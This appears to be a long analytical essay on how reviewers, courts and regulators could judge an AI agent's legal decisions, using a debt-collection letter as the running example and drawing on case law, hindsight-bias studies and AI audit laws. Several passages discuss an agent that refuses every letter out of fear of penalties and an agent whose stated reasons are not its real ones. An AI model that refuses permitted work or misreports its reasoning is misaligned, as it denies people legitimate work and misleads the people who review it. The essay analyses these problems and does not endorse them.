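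Sub-postmasters could seldom produce evidence of faults in Horizon, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records, including the lists of known errors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including Misra's, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

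Better seals would not have prevented most of this. Fujitsu did protect its archived transactions with checksums, a form of fingerprint, and its staff told courts so. But if a bug produces a false shortfall, the archive preserves the false figure unaltered. The sub-postmasters needed the list of known errors and an independent record of the money. For an AI agent, the equivalents are the developer's and deployer's lists of known faults, with the date each company learned of each fault, and receipts from the bank. A reviewer should ask for both before relying on a sealed log.

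From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice gathered evidence on replacing the presumption in criminal cases, but Parliament had not changed the law by the end of the year. The ministry suggested covering evidence that software generates and exempting material that a device only captures, such as text messages, photographs and breath tests. An agent's log of letters sent might therefore be exempt, while its legal conclusions might not. But the two kinds of evidence can be hard to tell apart, since Horizon's false shortfalls would have looked to most people like a simple record of the day's takings.

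## By what standard a past legal judgment should be judged

With a complete and unaltered file, the reviewer must still decide what counts as a bad decision. When the agent sent the New Mexico letter, no appeals court had ruled on whether a part payment restarts the four-year period for suing over a car bought on credit. The state's Supreme Court later decided that it does not, so the firm had threatened to sue over a debt it could no longer enforce. Whether the agent judged badly is a separate question that depends on the standard the reviewer applies.

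### Four standards for one letter

Reviewers in different fields ask one or more of these questions:

- **Was the decision correct?** The reviewer needs the facts and the law as courts now understand it. The agent's reasoning doesn't matter.
- **Was it reasonable on what was known?** She needs the statutes and rulings available that day, and a sense of what a competent lawyer would have made of them.
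- **Did the agent act in good faith?** She needs evidence of what moved the decision, which is hard to get from a file because the stated reasons may not be the real ones.
- **Did the agent follow the right procedure?** She needs the log and the firm's own rules, such as its 80% threshold for asking a lawyer.

The table applies these questions to three agents that handled the same account before the ruling.

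| Question | Sent the letter after reading all three sections | Sent the letter after reading only the revival section | Refused after reading only the four-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | No | No | Yes |
| Reasonable on what was known? | Arguably | Arguably, since the same argument was available | Yes |
| Good faith? | Probably, unless the manager's wish decided it | Unclear | Probably |
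| Right procedure? | Yes, by the firm's own rule | No | No |

The agent that refused was right by luck. It never saw the revival section, so it would probably misjudge a contract that the section did cover. The agent that read everything followed the firm's procedure and still sent an unlawful letter, so the firm should change the procedure.

A lawmaker can use more than one of these standards. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law often cancels the effect of an act instead of punishing someone, as when a court lets a person out of a contract she signed because of a misrepresentation. They suggest doing the same with contracts that an AI henchman obtains. Similarly, the debt firm might have to withdraw the letter and return any money the letter brought in, but pay a fine only if the decision was also unreasonable or dishonest.

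### Directors, agencies and debt collectors

Debt collection law judges a collector by whether it was correct, but allows a defence for honest errors. The collector must show that it did not intend the violation and that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. In *Jerman v Carlisle* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this defence does not cover a collector who misreads the federal debt collection Act itself. The Court left open whether the defence covers a misreading of state law, which is the mistake in the New Mexico letter. If the defence does cover it, the firm's main evidence would be its file.

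Company directors get far more protection. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware and other states presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the directors are not liable, even if their decision turns out disastrously. But they can be liable even for a decision that looked profitable. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), a board approved the sale of its company at well above the market price after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent in how they had reached the decision.

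The business judgment rule does not protect directors who intentionally cause a company to violate the law, because doing so breaches their duty of good faith, according to a passage quoted in Lawfare. A similar rule for AI agents would therefore excuse an agent that misread two conflicting statutes after proper research, but not one that knew a letter was unlawful and sent it anyway because few consumers complain.

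Applying a good-faith test to an AI agent requires some view of what the agent's intention is. Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed whether a mental state is something the subject actually has or whatever best explains its behaviour. They split evenly about humans, but most preferred some version of the behavioural view for AI systems. Many remained sceptical that AI systems have mental states at all. On the behavioural view, a reviewer can test good faith by rerunning the case without the manager's note.

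Federal agencies have to show their reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the highway safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency for not considering a rule that required airbags alone. A reviewer could check an AI agent's file the same way, by looking for an obvious option or a contrary statute that the agent ignored.

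Courts defer less to an agency's reading of the law. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even if the agency's reading is reasonable. An AI agent's opinion on New Mexico's two statutes would deserve no more deference than an agency's reading.

### Reasons given at the time

*SEC v Chenery* (1943) concerned an SEC order that stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission based the order on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and it refused to consider other grounds that the commission's lawyers offered in court. Since then, courts have judged an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted.

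The agency can try again with new reasons. The SEC did so, reaching the same result on the managers' shares, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The rule makes the officials who decide responsible for the reasoning, instead of the lawyers who defend the decision afterwards, though critics see repeating the decision as a waste of time.

The Chenery rule suits AI agents well because a language model can easily produce new justifications. Suppose that after the consumer complains, the firm asks a newer model to defend the letter. The model finds a clause in the contract that selects Michigan law, under which a part payment does restart the period. If a court would apply that clause, the letter may have been lawful, and the firm should not pay for a violation it didn't commit. But the agent never considered the clause, so its research was still faulty. The reviewer should judge the research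 on the reasons sealed before the letter went out, and the firm should still correct the agent.

Judging an agency on its stated reasons works badly if those reasons are false. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the government wanted to ask about citizenship in the census and said this would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court compared that explanation with the internal record, found it "contrived" and sent the decision back. Reviewers of AI agents would need the same power to check stated reasons against other records.

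### Levels of confidence in tax law

US tax law has the most developed rules for acting on uncertain law. The regulations rank positions by how well the legal authorities support them, but give a number only for "more likely than not" (above 50%). The other percentages below are practitioners' rules of thumb.

| Level | Rough chance of winning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20% or more | Usually avoids a penalty if the return discloses the position |
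| Substantial authority | About 40% | Usually avoids a penalty without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | A paid preparer must reasonably believe this of a tax shelter to avoid a penalty |

A taxpayer who loses still owes the tax and interest. The level of support affects only the penalty, which is usually 20% of the underpayment. Substantial authority is an objective test, so neither the taxpayer's own belief nor the chance that nobody will audit the return counts. The authorities need only have been strong enough when the taxpayer filed the return or at the end of the tax year, so a later court ruling does not create a penalty.

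By this test, the debt firm probably had substantial authority before any appeals court had ruled, because the revival section covers "any partial or installment payment". The buyers probably had it too, since the tax rules allow more than one position to have substantial authority. The firm would avoid a penalty but would still owe the consumer a remedy. The agent's stated confidence of 85% would make no difference.

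This is the most promising model for AI agents because it separates correcting a mistake from punishing it, and it sets the date for judging the law. But it needs to require more support, perhaps "more likely than not", before an agent acts against someone outside the firm in a way that is hard to undo. When a taxpayer's doubtful claim fails, the Treasury gets its money back with interest, but a consumer who has paid or lost sleep over an unlawful threat may get nothing. The stricter standard would be a rule for penalties in general, since Regulation F already forbids the threat however good the collector's argument was.

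### Hindsight bias

Every standard except correctness requires the reviewer to ignore what happened later, and people are bad at this. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which makes people assume that whoever caused it was careless.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect on a legal judgment. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city's drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. The students had to apply Judge Learned Hand's formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability, so the city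 had to hire the operator only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened. The others heard nearly identical testimony from the same six witnesses at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In one version of the trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

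| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Most students at the trials condemned a choice that three-quarters of the students at the hearing would have made. The warning made almost no difference. With groups this small, the true gap between the hearing and the two trials combined could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students also decided alone, whereas juries deliberate. A trial may prompt people to look for someone to blame, but students at the trials also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, as hindsight bias predicts.

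Judges make a similar mistake about legal questions. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a case to federal magistrate judges, told them how the appeal had ended, and asked which result they would have predicted. The judges tended to pick whichever result they had been told. A reviewer who knows that the New Mexico buyers won is likely to think that any competent agent would have predicted it.

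Outcomes are still evidence of how good a decision was, as *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues. The article also argues that courts have no consistent approach to this evidence. Suppose half of an agent's arguments are strong, with a 60% chance of winning in court, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. If an argument loses, the chance that it was weak rises from 50% to 67%. The reviewer should think somewhat less of the argument, but one loss is far from proof that it was weak.

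A reviewer can learn much more from many outcomes than from one. If an agent claimed 85% confidence on 100 separate legal questions and courts rejected its reading on 40 of them, it was badly overconfident. But a thousand letters that relied on the same revival argument would count as only one question. Courts also rule only on disputes that people bring.

### Whether a record made at the time helps

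A file shows what the agent knew, but having one doesn't eliminate hindsight bias. The bias appeared in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment even though all the students had copies of two documents from the case, including the city's memo about the dangers of the bridge. The experiment did not compare groups with and without documents, so it can't show whether the documents reduced the bias somewhat.

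A 1991 study of doctors is closer to file review, because its reviewers read accounts of other doctors' work. Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 experienced anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Different reviewers read the same description of a case, except that the injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

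An honest record can make hindsight bias worse. The city's memo recommended considering an operator, and that recommendation looks damning after a flood. The debt agent wrote that the priority section "may point the other way", and a reviewer who knows the ruling may read this as an admission. If inspectors punish candid doubts, firms will prefer agents that don't record them.

The record makes a better remedy possible, which is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. A jury knows there was an accident, or there would be no trial. But a regulator can give a lawyer the New Mexico file up to the moment the agent decided, without the complaint or the later ruling, and ask what she would have done. She would have to be someone who doesn't know the case, such as a lawyer from another state. An AI reviewer's training data may include the ruling, so the regulator could use a model trained before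 the ruling or change the state and section numbers in the file.

The regulator can also draw files at random soon after the agent acts, before anyone knows the outcome. A reviewer who knows the outcome should write out the best case for the opposite result before reaching a view. Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias worked better when people had to state reasons for the opposite result than when they were only told to try harder.

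### Reasonable compared with whom?

The reviewer also needs something to compare an AI agent with. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that American law's reasonable person standard is a useful guide for AI systems because it already governs the human behaviour they imitate. The standard appears in nearly every area of law, so an agent that met it would satisfy a large part of its legal duties.

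Language models can already imitate some of these judgments. Lawfare describes research by Yonathan Arbel in which models, like human jurors, gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Most scholars think jurors should do the reverse. An AI reviewer with this tendency might excuse the New Mexico letter because many collectors were sending similar ones.

Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that comparing AI with humans is too lenient a standard, since AI should outperform people at many tasks. But there may be too few similar AI systems to compare an agent only with other agents. Diamantis would therefore treat an AI system as negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity.

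Suppose people write 600,000 debt letters a year and break the law in 3 of every 1,000, while AI agents write 400,000 and break it in 1 of every 1,000. The combined rate is 2.2 per 1,000, so an agent with a rate of 1.5 passes. If AI agents later write 900,000 of the million letters, the combined rate falls to 1.2, and the same agent fails. The standard becomes stricter as better systems spread, which Diamantis considers one of its main attractions.

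In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis said that a company whose self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone would escape liability if the car caused fewer accidents than the baseline. By the same reasoning, a consumer who received a plainly unlawful letter would have no negligence claim if the agent was better than average overall. Companies would have a reason to release safer agents, but victims would bear the losses from the remaining mistakes.

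Diamantis's standard also depends on knowing the rate of injury. Police and insurers hear about most serious car crashes, but hardly anyone counts unlawful debt letters, so inspectors would have to estimate the rate from samples. If a firm gives its agent only the disputed accounts and its clerks the easy ones, the agent will look worse than the clerks even if it is better at the work. An agent that refuses everything would pass, because it causes no injury to consumers. Inspectors using this standard would therefore have to compare similar accounts and count wrongful refusals as errors.

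Karni Chagal-Feferkorn proposes considering the agent and its developer together. The more reasonably the agent behaved, the less the law would demand of the developer. She also suggests that algorithms might face a higher standard than people, just as specialists face a higher one than general practitioners.

### More research without more refusals

Hand's formula gives a good reason to expect more research from an agent than from a clerk. Suppose an unlawful letter does $200 of harm. An extra check that takes a clerk 20 minutes at $30 an hour costs the firm $10, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an unlawful letter by more than 5 percentage points. An agent can run a similar check for perhaps 20 cents, so its check is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.1 points. An agent should therefore keep reading after it finds the revival section, even though a clerk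 might reasonably stop there.

An agent that researches long enough can find some argument against almost any letter, and a firm that fears penalties may have it refuse every time. Lawfare notes that developers already struggle to avoid both excessive refusal and excessive compliance. Workshop participants also discussed a military example, in which an autonomous weapon endangers allied soldiers by wrongly refusing to engage a lawful target.

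Suppose a firm has 1,000 accounts, and each debt has a 90% chance of being enforceable. If an agent refuses to threaten any of the debtors because it isn't 95% sure that each debt is enforceable, it prevents about 100 unlawful threats and about 900 lawful ones. If each unlawful threat does $200 of harm and each lawful one is worth $100 to the firm, the agent prevents $20,000 of harm and costs the firm $90,000.

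An agent can be held to a higher duty to research without being held to a higher level of certainty before acting. It should search more thoroughly than a busy clerk, then act on about the same odds as a careful lawyer would. If the search uncovers a real conflict between statutes, the firm can ask a lawyer for one opinion, which the agent can apply to every similar account.

### Reading the law or predicting a court

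Two agents could do the same research and still reach different answers if one relies on its own reading of the law and the other predicts what a court would decide. An agent's own reading depends on its approach to interpretation. The phrase "any partial or installment payment" looks decisive to an agent that follows the literal words of a statute, but one that looks for the legislature's purpose may doubt that legislators wanted a trivial payment to revive an old debt. As Lawfare points out, whoever designs the agent has to choose between these approaches, perhaps without realising it.

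Having the agent predict what a court would do avoids much of that choice, and a reviewer can score the predictions against later rulings. But the designer must still specify which court and what kind of prediction. In the state courts for which the Pew Charitable Trusts found data in 2020, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits ended in a default judgment, usually because the consumer never responded. An agent that predicted the actual result of a lawsuit would therefore conclude that the firm usually wins, even when the debt is time-barred.

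The agent should instead predict how the state's highest court would rule if the consumer appeared with a competent lawyer. Federal judges already do this when they apply a state law that the state's courts have left unclear. Lawyers call it an "Erie guess", after a 1938 Supreme Court case. O'Keefe and colleagues use this practice as a precedent for barring an agent from counting on bribes or hidden evidence when predicting a ruling. The tax rule that ignores the odds of an audit has the same purpose.

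A prediction alone is a poor record of reasons, though. A reviewer who reads "a 70% chance that the court would accept the revival argument" learns how much risk the agent took, but not whether it noticed the priority section. Lawfare's report also stresses that explanations of legal conclusions matter in their own right, because people need them to contest a decision. It is probably best for the agent to set out the arguments on both sides, predict the ruling, and record any disagreement between its own reading and the prediction. For questions that no court is likely to hear, it would have to rely on the arguments and ask a person more often.

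### Regulators, courts and private auditors

Courts have the final word on what the law requires, and each side can challenge the other's case. But courts see only the disputes that somebody brings, usually years later and with the outcome known, so they would almost never hear about an agent that wrongly refused to write to a debtor.

A regulator can inspect refusals as well as letters, choose files at random and compare firms. Its weaknesses are a limited budget and changes in political leadership, as the audit board's history shows. Private auditors could examine more files than most regulators, but the firm usually pays them, and they have no authority to settle an open legal question.

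In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual outside audits of AI developers. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditors will check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to come under its law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

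California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to hire an outside auditor every year. Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with who might do such work, but neither had become law by the end of that year. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify developers under state supervision.

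The Illinois audits examine developers, not the businesses that use agents, and concern catastrophic risks such as help with building a biological weapon, so they will not review individual legal decisions like the New Mexico letter. The law does not cover debt collectors. Consumers couldn't use it in court either, because only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported when the bill passed.

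TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether an agent's reading of two New Mexico statutes was reasonable, and much weaker if they only checked whether the agent had opened both statutes and asked a lawyer when the firm's rules required it.

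Each reviewer could therefore use the standard it applies best. Private auditors would check procedure across many files and pass doubtful legal readings to the regulator, whose lawyers would judge reasonableness without seeing the outcome. Courts would decide what the law is. Because good faith takes the most work to test, it would matter mainly when a regulator suspected that a firm or its agent had deliberately broken the law.

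### Using past rulings to guide later decisions

A reviewer's decision could help other firms as well as the one under review. The IRS answers individual taxpayers' questions in private letter rulings and publishes them with the names removed. These rulings aren't binding for other taxpayers, but they count as authority in deciding whether a position had substantial support. A regulator of AI agents could publish a short summary of each close case, with the facts, the legal question, the answer and the date. Every agent could search these summaries before acting, and a firm that ignored a ruling on the same facts would struggle to show that its decision was reasonable.

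The reviewer should decide whether the letter was lawful as well as whether the agent's decision was reasonable. American courts often leave the first question open in lawsuits against officials, who escape damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. Since *Pearson v Callahan* (2009), a judge can dismiss such a case because the rule was unclear without deciding what the rule is, so the next official can make the same excuse. If a regulator ruled only that the agent's decision to send the New Mexico letter was reasonable, other agents might keep sending it.

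Software can adopt a new ruling within hours, even if the ruling is wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change the law for all AI agents at once, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges from around the country should hear such disputes first. A regulator could similarly have several lawyers decide a close case independently and publish any dissent.

Regulators can also withdraw guidance that an agent relied on. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act protects a collector from liability under the Act if it follows one of the bureau's advisory opinions in good faith, even if the bureau later withdraws the opinion or a court finds it wrong. To claim that protection for an agent's letter, the firm would need a file showing which opinion the agent read and that it was still in force when the letter went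 out.

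## Who may see an agent's records

To claim that protection, the firm has to show somebody its file. The consumer may want the same file to prove that the letter was unlawful, and a regulator may want many similar files. Each of them would see information that someone else would rather keep secret.

### Three interests in secrecy

The firm has the most obvious interest in keeping the records private. The file for the New Mexico letter contains the firm's standing instructions, its 80% threshold for asking a lawyer, and the agent's remark that one statute "may point the other way". A competitor could copy the instructions, and the consumer's lawyer would use the remark against the firm in court.

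The file also holds the consumer's address, her loan contract and her bank's reference for the $50. She may need the file more than anyone, and she has the most to lose if strangers read it. The firm can exploit that risk by citing its consumers' privacy to refuse another debtor's lawyer who asks for similar files to show a pattern.

The public benefits when people ask what the law is before they act. Courts therefore protect conversations with lawyers, since a client who fears disclosure will leave out awkward facts and get worse advice. People now ask AI systems many of the same questions without that protection. Malkin (2026) reports in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* that when US prosecutors charged a man with starting the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles, officials cited his ChatGPT history. It included a question about whether a person is at fault if cigarettes start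 a fire. An innocent person worried about a dropped cigarette might have asked the same thing.

No single rule protects all three interests. Blacking out the consumer's name leaves the firm's instructions exposed. Ordering her lawyer not to share those instructions doesn't help someone who is afraid to ask a legal question. A privilege for such questions would help, but it would also conceal a manager's question about how to get an unlawful letter past the agent.

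### Discovery and the duty to preserve

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, the documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and worth the effort of producing given what is at stake. They don't have to be admissible as evidence. The consumer could ask for the letter, the log and the statement of reasons, and probably for the files on other New Mexico car loans. If the firm objects, the judge can narrow the request or issue a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and how they may use them.

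The firm can't hand over what it has deleted. Rule 37(e), which the federal courts rewrote in 2015, governs lost electronic records. It applies only if three things are true:

1. The firm should have kept the record because a lawsuit had started or was reasonably foreseeable.
2. The firm lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore the record or get it from another source.

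The judge may then order only what is needed to repair the harm to the other side, such as letting the consumer tell the jury about the missing log. The judge may impose severe sanctions only after finding that the firm meant to deprive the consumer of the evidence. These sanctions include telling the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable to the firm, or entering judgment for the consumer.

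Suppose the firm's software deletes logs after 30 days. The consumer complained 12 days after the letter, so the firm should have stopped the deletion for her file then. If nobody thought of it, the court can at most order measures to make up for the harm the missing log does to her case. If a manager let the deletion run because he knew what the log contained, the firm could lose the case. If she had complained on day 40, after the log was deleted, Rule 37(e) would probably not have helped her. Regulation F may have required the firm to keep the log for three years, but under the official note to Rule 37(e), breaking a separate retention rule doesn't by itself prove a failure to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

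The rule also never requires anyone to create a record. Companies can take advantage of this, and Google did something similar. Its internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and Google left that choice to employees even after Epic Games sued it in 2020. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the case, and he let the jury infer that the deleted chats would have hurt the company. Google's mistake was to continue after the lawsuit began. A debt collector that deleted its agent's logs after 24 hours, but promptly suspended deletion whenever it received a complaint, would be much harder to sanction under this rule.

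### Chats that users had deleted

Even if a deployer deletes its own log, the developer may still have a copy. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. The order applied even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered "temporary chats" and the output of business customers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface, unless those customers had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

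OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The court refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to protect his own conversations. The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved this in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside.

In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations. OpenAI had removed identifying details but objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Stein upheld this order too, on 5 January 2026. He found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations which they voluntarily disclosed to ChatGPT and which OpenAI keeps in the normal course of business.

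This partly helps reviewers of AI agents. If the debt firm had used OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025 and wiped its own logs, OpenAI might still have had a record of the inputs and outputs that the firm could not alter. But nearly all the people whose conversations OpenAI had to keep or hand over had no part in the dispute and no say in it. Removing names does not fully protect them either. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under code numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

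### Motive, care and method

Most AI records that have mattered in court so far are conversations in which a person asked for help. These logs record what the person typed, so they are more reliable on that point than an agent's statement of its reasons, which may be false.

Vice Chancellor Will's opinion for the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) relies heavily on such evidence. Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well enough. In 2025 Krafton forecast that a new game would trigger an extra payment of about $192 million. A colleague warned Krafton's chief executive that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause probably wouldn't cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive then asked ChatGPT, and its response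 was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

He kept going and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, set up a task force. ChatGPT later drafted a plan that included locking the studio out of its own publishing platform. Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed the three leaders, claiming that they meant to release the game too early. In court, it gave different reasons. The court found the new reasons pretextual and reinstated the studio's chief executive.

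Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. Deleting them did little to help him, because he had told a colleague over Slack what the chatbot answered and had sent the later plan to his head of strategy. If a manager put the same questions to an agent and told nobody, the agent's log would be the only record.

A log can also show whether a person was careful. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons gave the English High Court an insolvency rule with invented wording. When Judge Mullen asked about it, the lawyer used AI again to draft the explanation, which was also wrong. The firm handed over the chat transcripts, which ran to 59 pages according to Gatehouse Law's *The Ghost in the Machine*. They showed that the chatbot had made up the text but had also told the lawyer to check it against the statute,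 a warning it gave repeatedly, according to the law firm Conyers.

The judge concluded from the transcripts that the lawyer had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" (quoted in the Law Gazette) and that two senior colleagues had failed to supervise. Without the transcripts, the lawyer could have blamed the software for everything. The judge also gave the firm credit for handing them over. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes, reports that he declined to begin contempt proceedings and considered a referral to the regulator enough. That gives firms a reason to keep such records, at least if they expect a judge to find out anyway. A similar log for an AI agent would show whether an employee read the agent's doubts before approving a letter.

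The law is less settled on whether the other side may see the steps behind an expert's work. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell in Connecticut. Its expert on the history of climate science, Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private server to filter the documents Shell had handed over. Shell wanted the prompts, and on 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to produce them. He reasoned that choosing which documents to read was part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

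CLF argued that the two sides had agreed to keep experts' notes out of discovery, but Farrish found the agreement too unclear to cover prompts. CLF also said there were no prompts, only search terms. Farrish was unconvinced because the expert's assistant had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration. If CLF still finds nothing after a diligent search, it must say so in a signed response, and the court can penalise it if the response is untrue.

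CLF objected on 2 June, arguing among other things that Farrish applied a general test of relevance instead of the narrower rule for experts, and that Shell never made a formal request, according to Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*. Shell answered that AI deserves no "special, unwritten discovery rules", as Gina Kim (2026) reported in *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* also reports Shell's argument that it can't cross-examine Oreskes properly without knowing how the AI affected her opinions. The district judge suspended the order while he considered the objection and had not ruled by June 2026.

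Shell has a good point, whatever the rules on experts require. A filter that missed half the relevant documents would give the expert a distorted selection to read. The debt agent's search terms matter for the same reason. A search for "payment revives debt" would find the revival section but might well miss the section that gives other statutes priority.

### Is an agent's legal analysis privileged?

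On 10 February 2026, two American judges ruled on whether a person's legal work with a chatbot is private, with opposite results.

Bradley Heppner, the defendant in *United States v. Heppner* (Judge Rakoff, 2026), was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write 31 documents on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized the documents. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (Magistrate Judge Patti, 2026), a woman suing a company without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the company asked for everything about her use of AI.

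The cases involve two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of a lawsuit, and showing that material to someone else is less likely to end the protection.

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the chatbot | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | A civil plaintiff acting as her own lawyer |
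| Attorney-client privilege | None: Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure | Not the basis of the decision |
| Work product | None: lawyers neither requested the documents nor had their strategy revealed by them | Protected: she prepared the material for her own lawsuit |
| Effect of sharing with the AI company | Loses any privilege the information had | Does not lose work-product protection, since the AI company is not an opponent |

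The rulings differ partly because of the facts. Warner was her own lawyer, so her notes were a lawyer's notes, and Patti also found the company's request late and irrelevant. But the judges also disagree about what a chatbot is. Patti calls such programs "tools, not persons", while Rakoff treats Claude as a third party to whom the user discloses information. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff's view. Rakoff suggested that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed the client to use it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions he left undecided, including how the analysis would change for a tool that isn't open to the public.

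Neither case involved an agent that analysed the law and then acted on it. For the debt letter, attorney-client privilege looks unlikely, because no lawyer took part. A contract in which the developer promises confidentiality would address Rakoff's point about the privacy policy, but the agent still wouldn't be a lawyer.

Work product protection is a closer question, since a letter threatening to sue anticipates a lawsuit. But in New York's federal courts, the protection doesn't cover documents that a business would have written in much the same form even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. The agent writes a statement of reasons for every letter, and few letters lead to a lawsuit.

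The nearest precedent is a tax case. The manufacturer Textron kept spreadsheets, prepared with lawyers' help, that listed its doubtful tax positions and estimated its percentage chance of winning a dispute over each, like the agent's 85%. The IRS demanded the spreadsheets, and in 2009 a federal appeals court ruled 3–2 that they were not protected as work product, because Textron had prepared them for its financial statements. Another appeals court gave more protection to a similar document in 2010, so a firm elsewhere might be able to withhold its records.

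A firm can try to strengthen its claim to privilege by putting its lawyers in charge of the AI. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) recommends setting up legal chatbots as agents of the company's lawyers. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers employees' questions. If it also protected the records of an agent that sends letters, every firm would do it, and reviewers could not see the agent's statement of reasons, legal sources or stated confidence.

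Existing law limits this somewhat. Privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so the consumer could still get the payment dates and the letter. Privilege also doesn't protect a client who uses a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud. A firm that relies on the agent's analysis to show that it made an honest mistake generally has to disclose that analysis.

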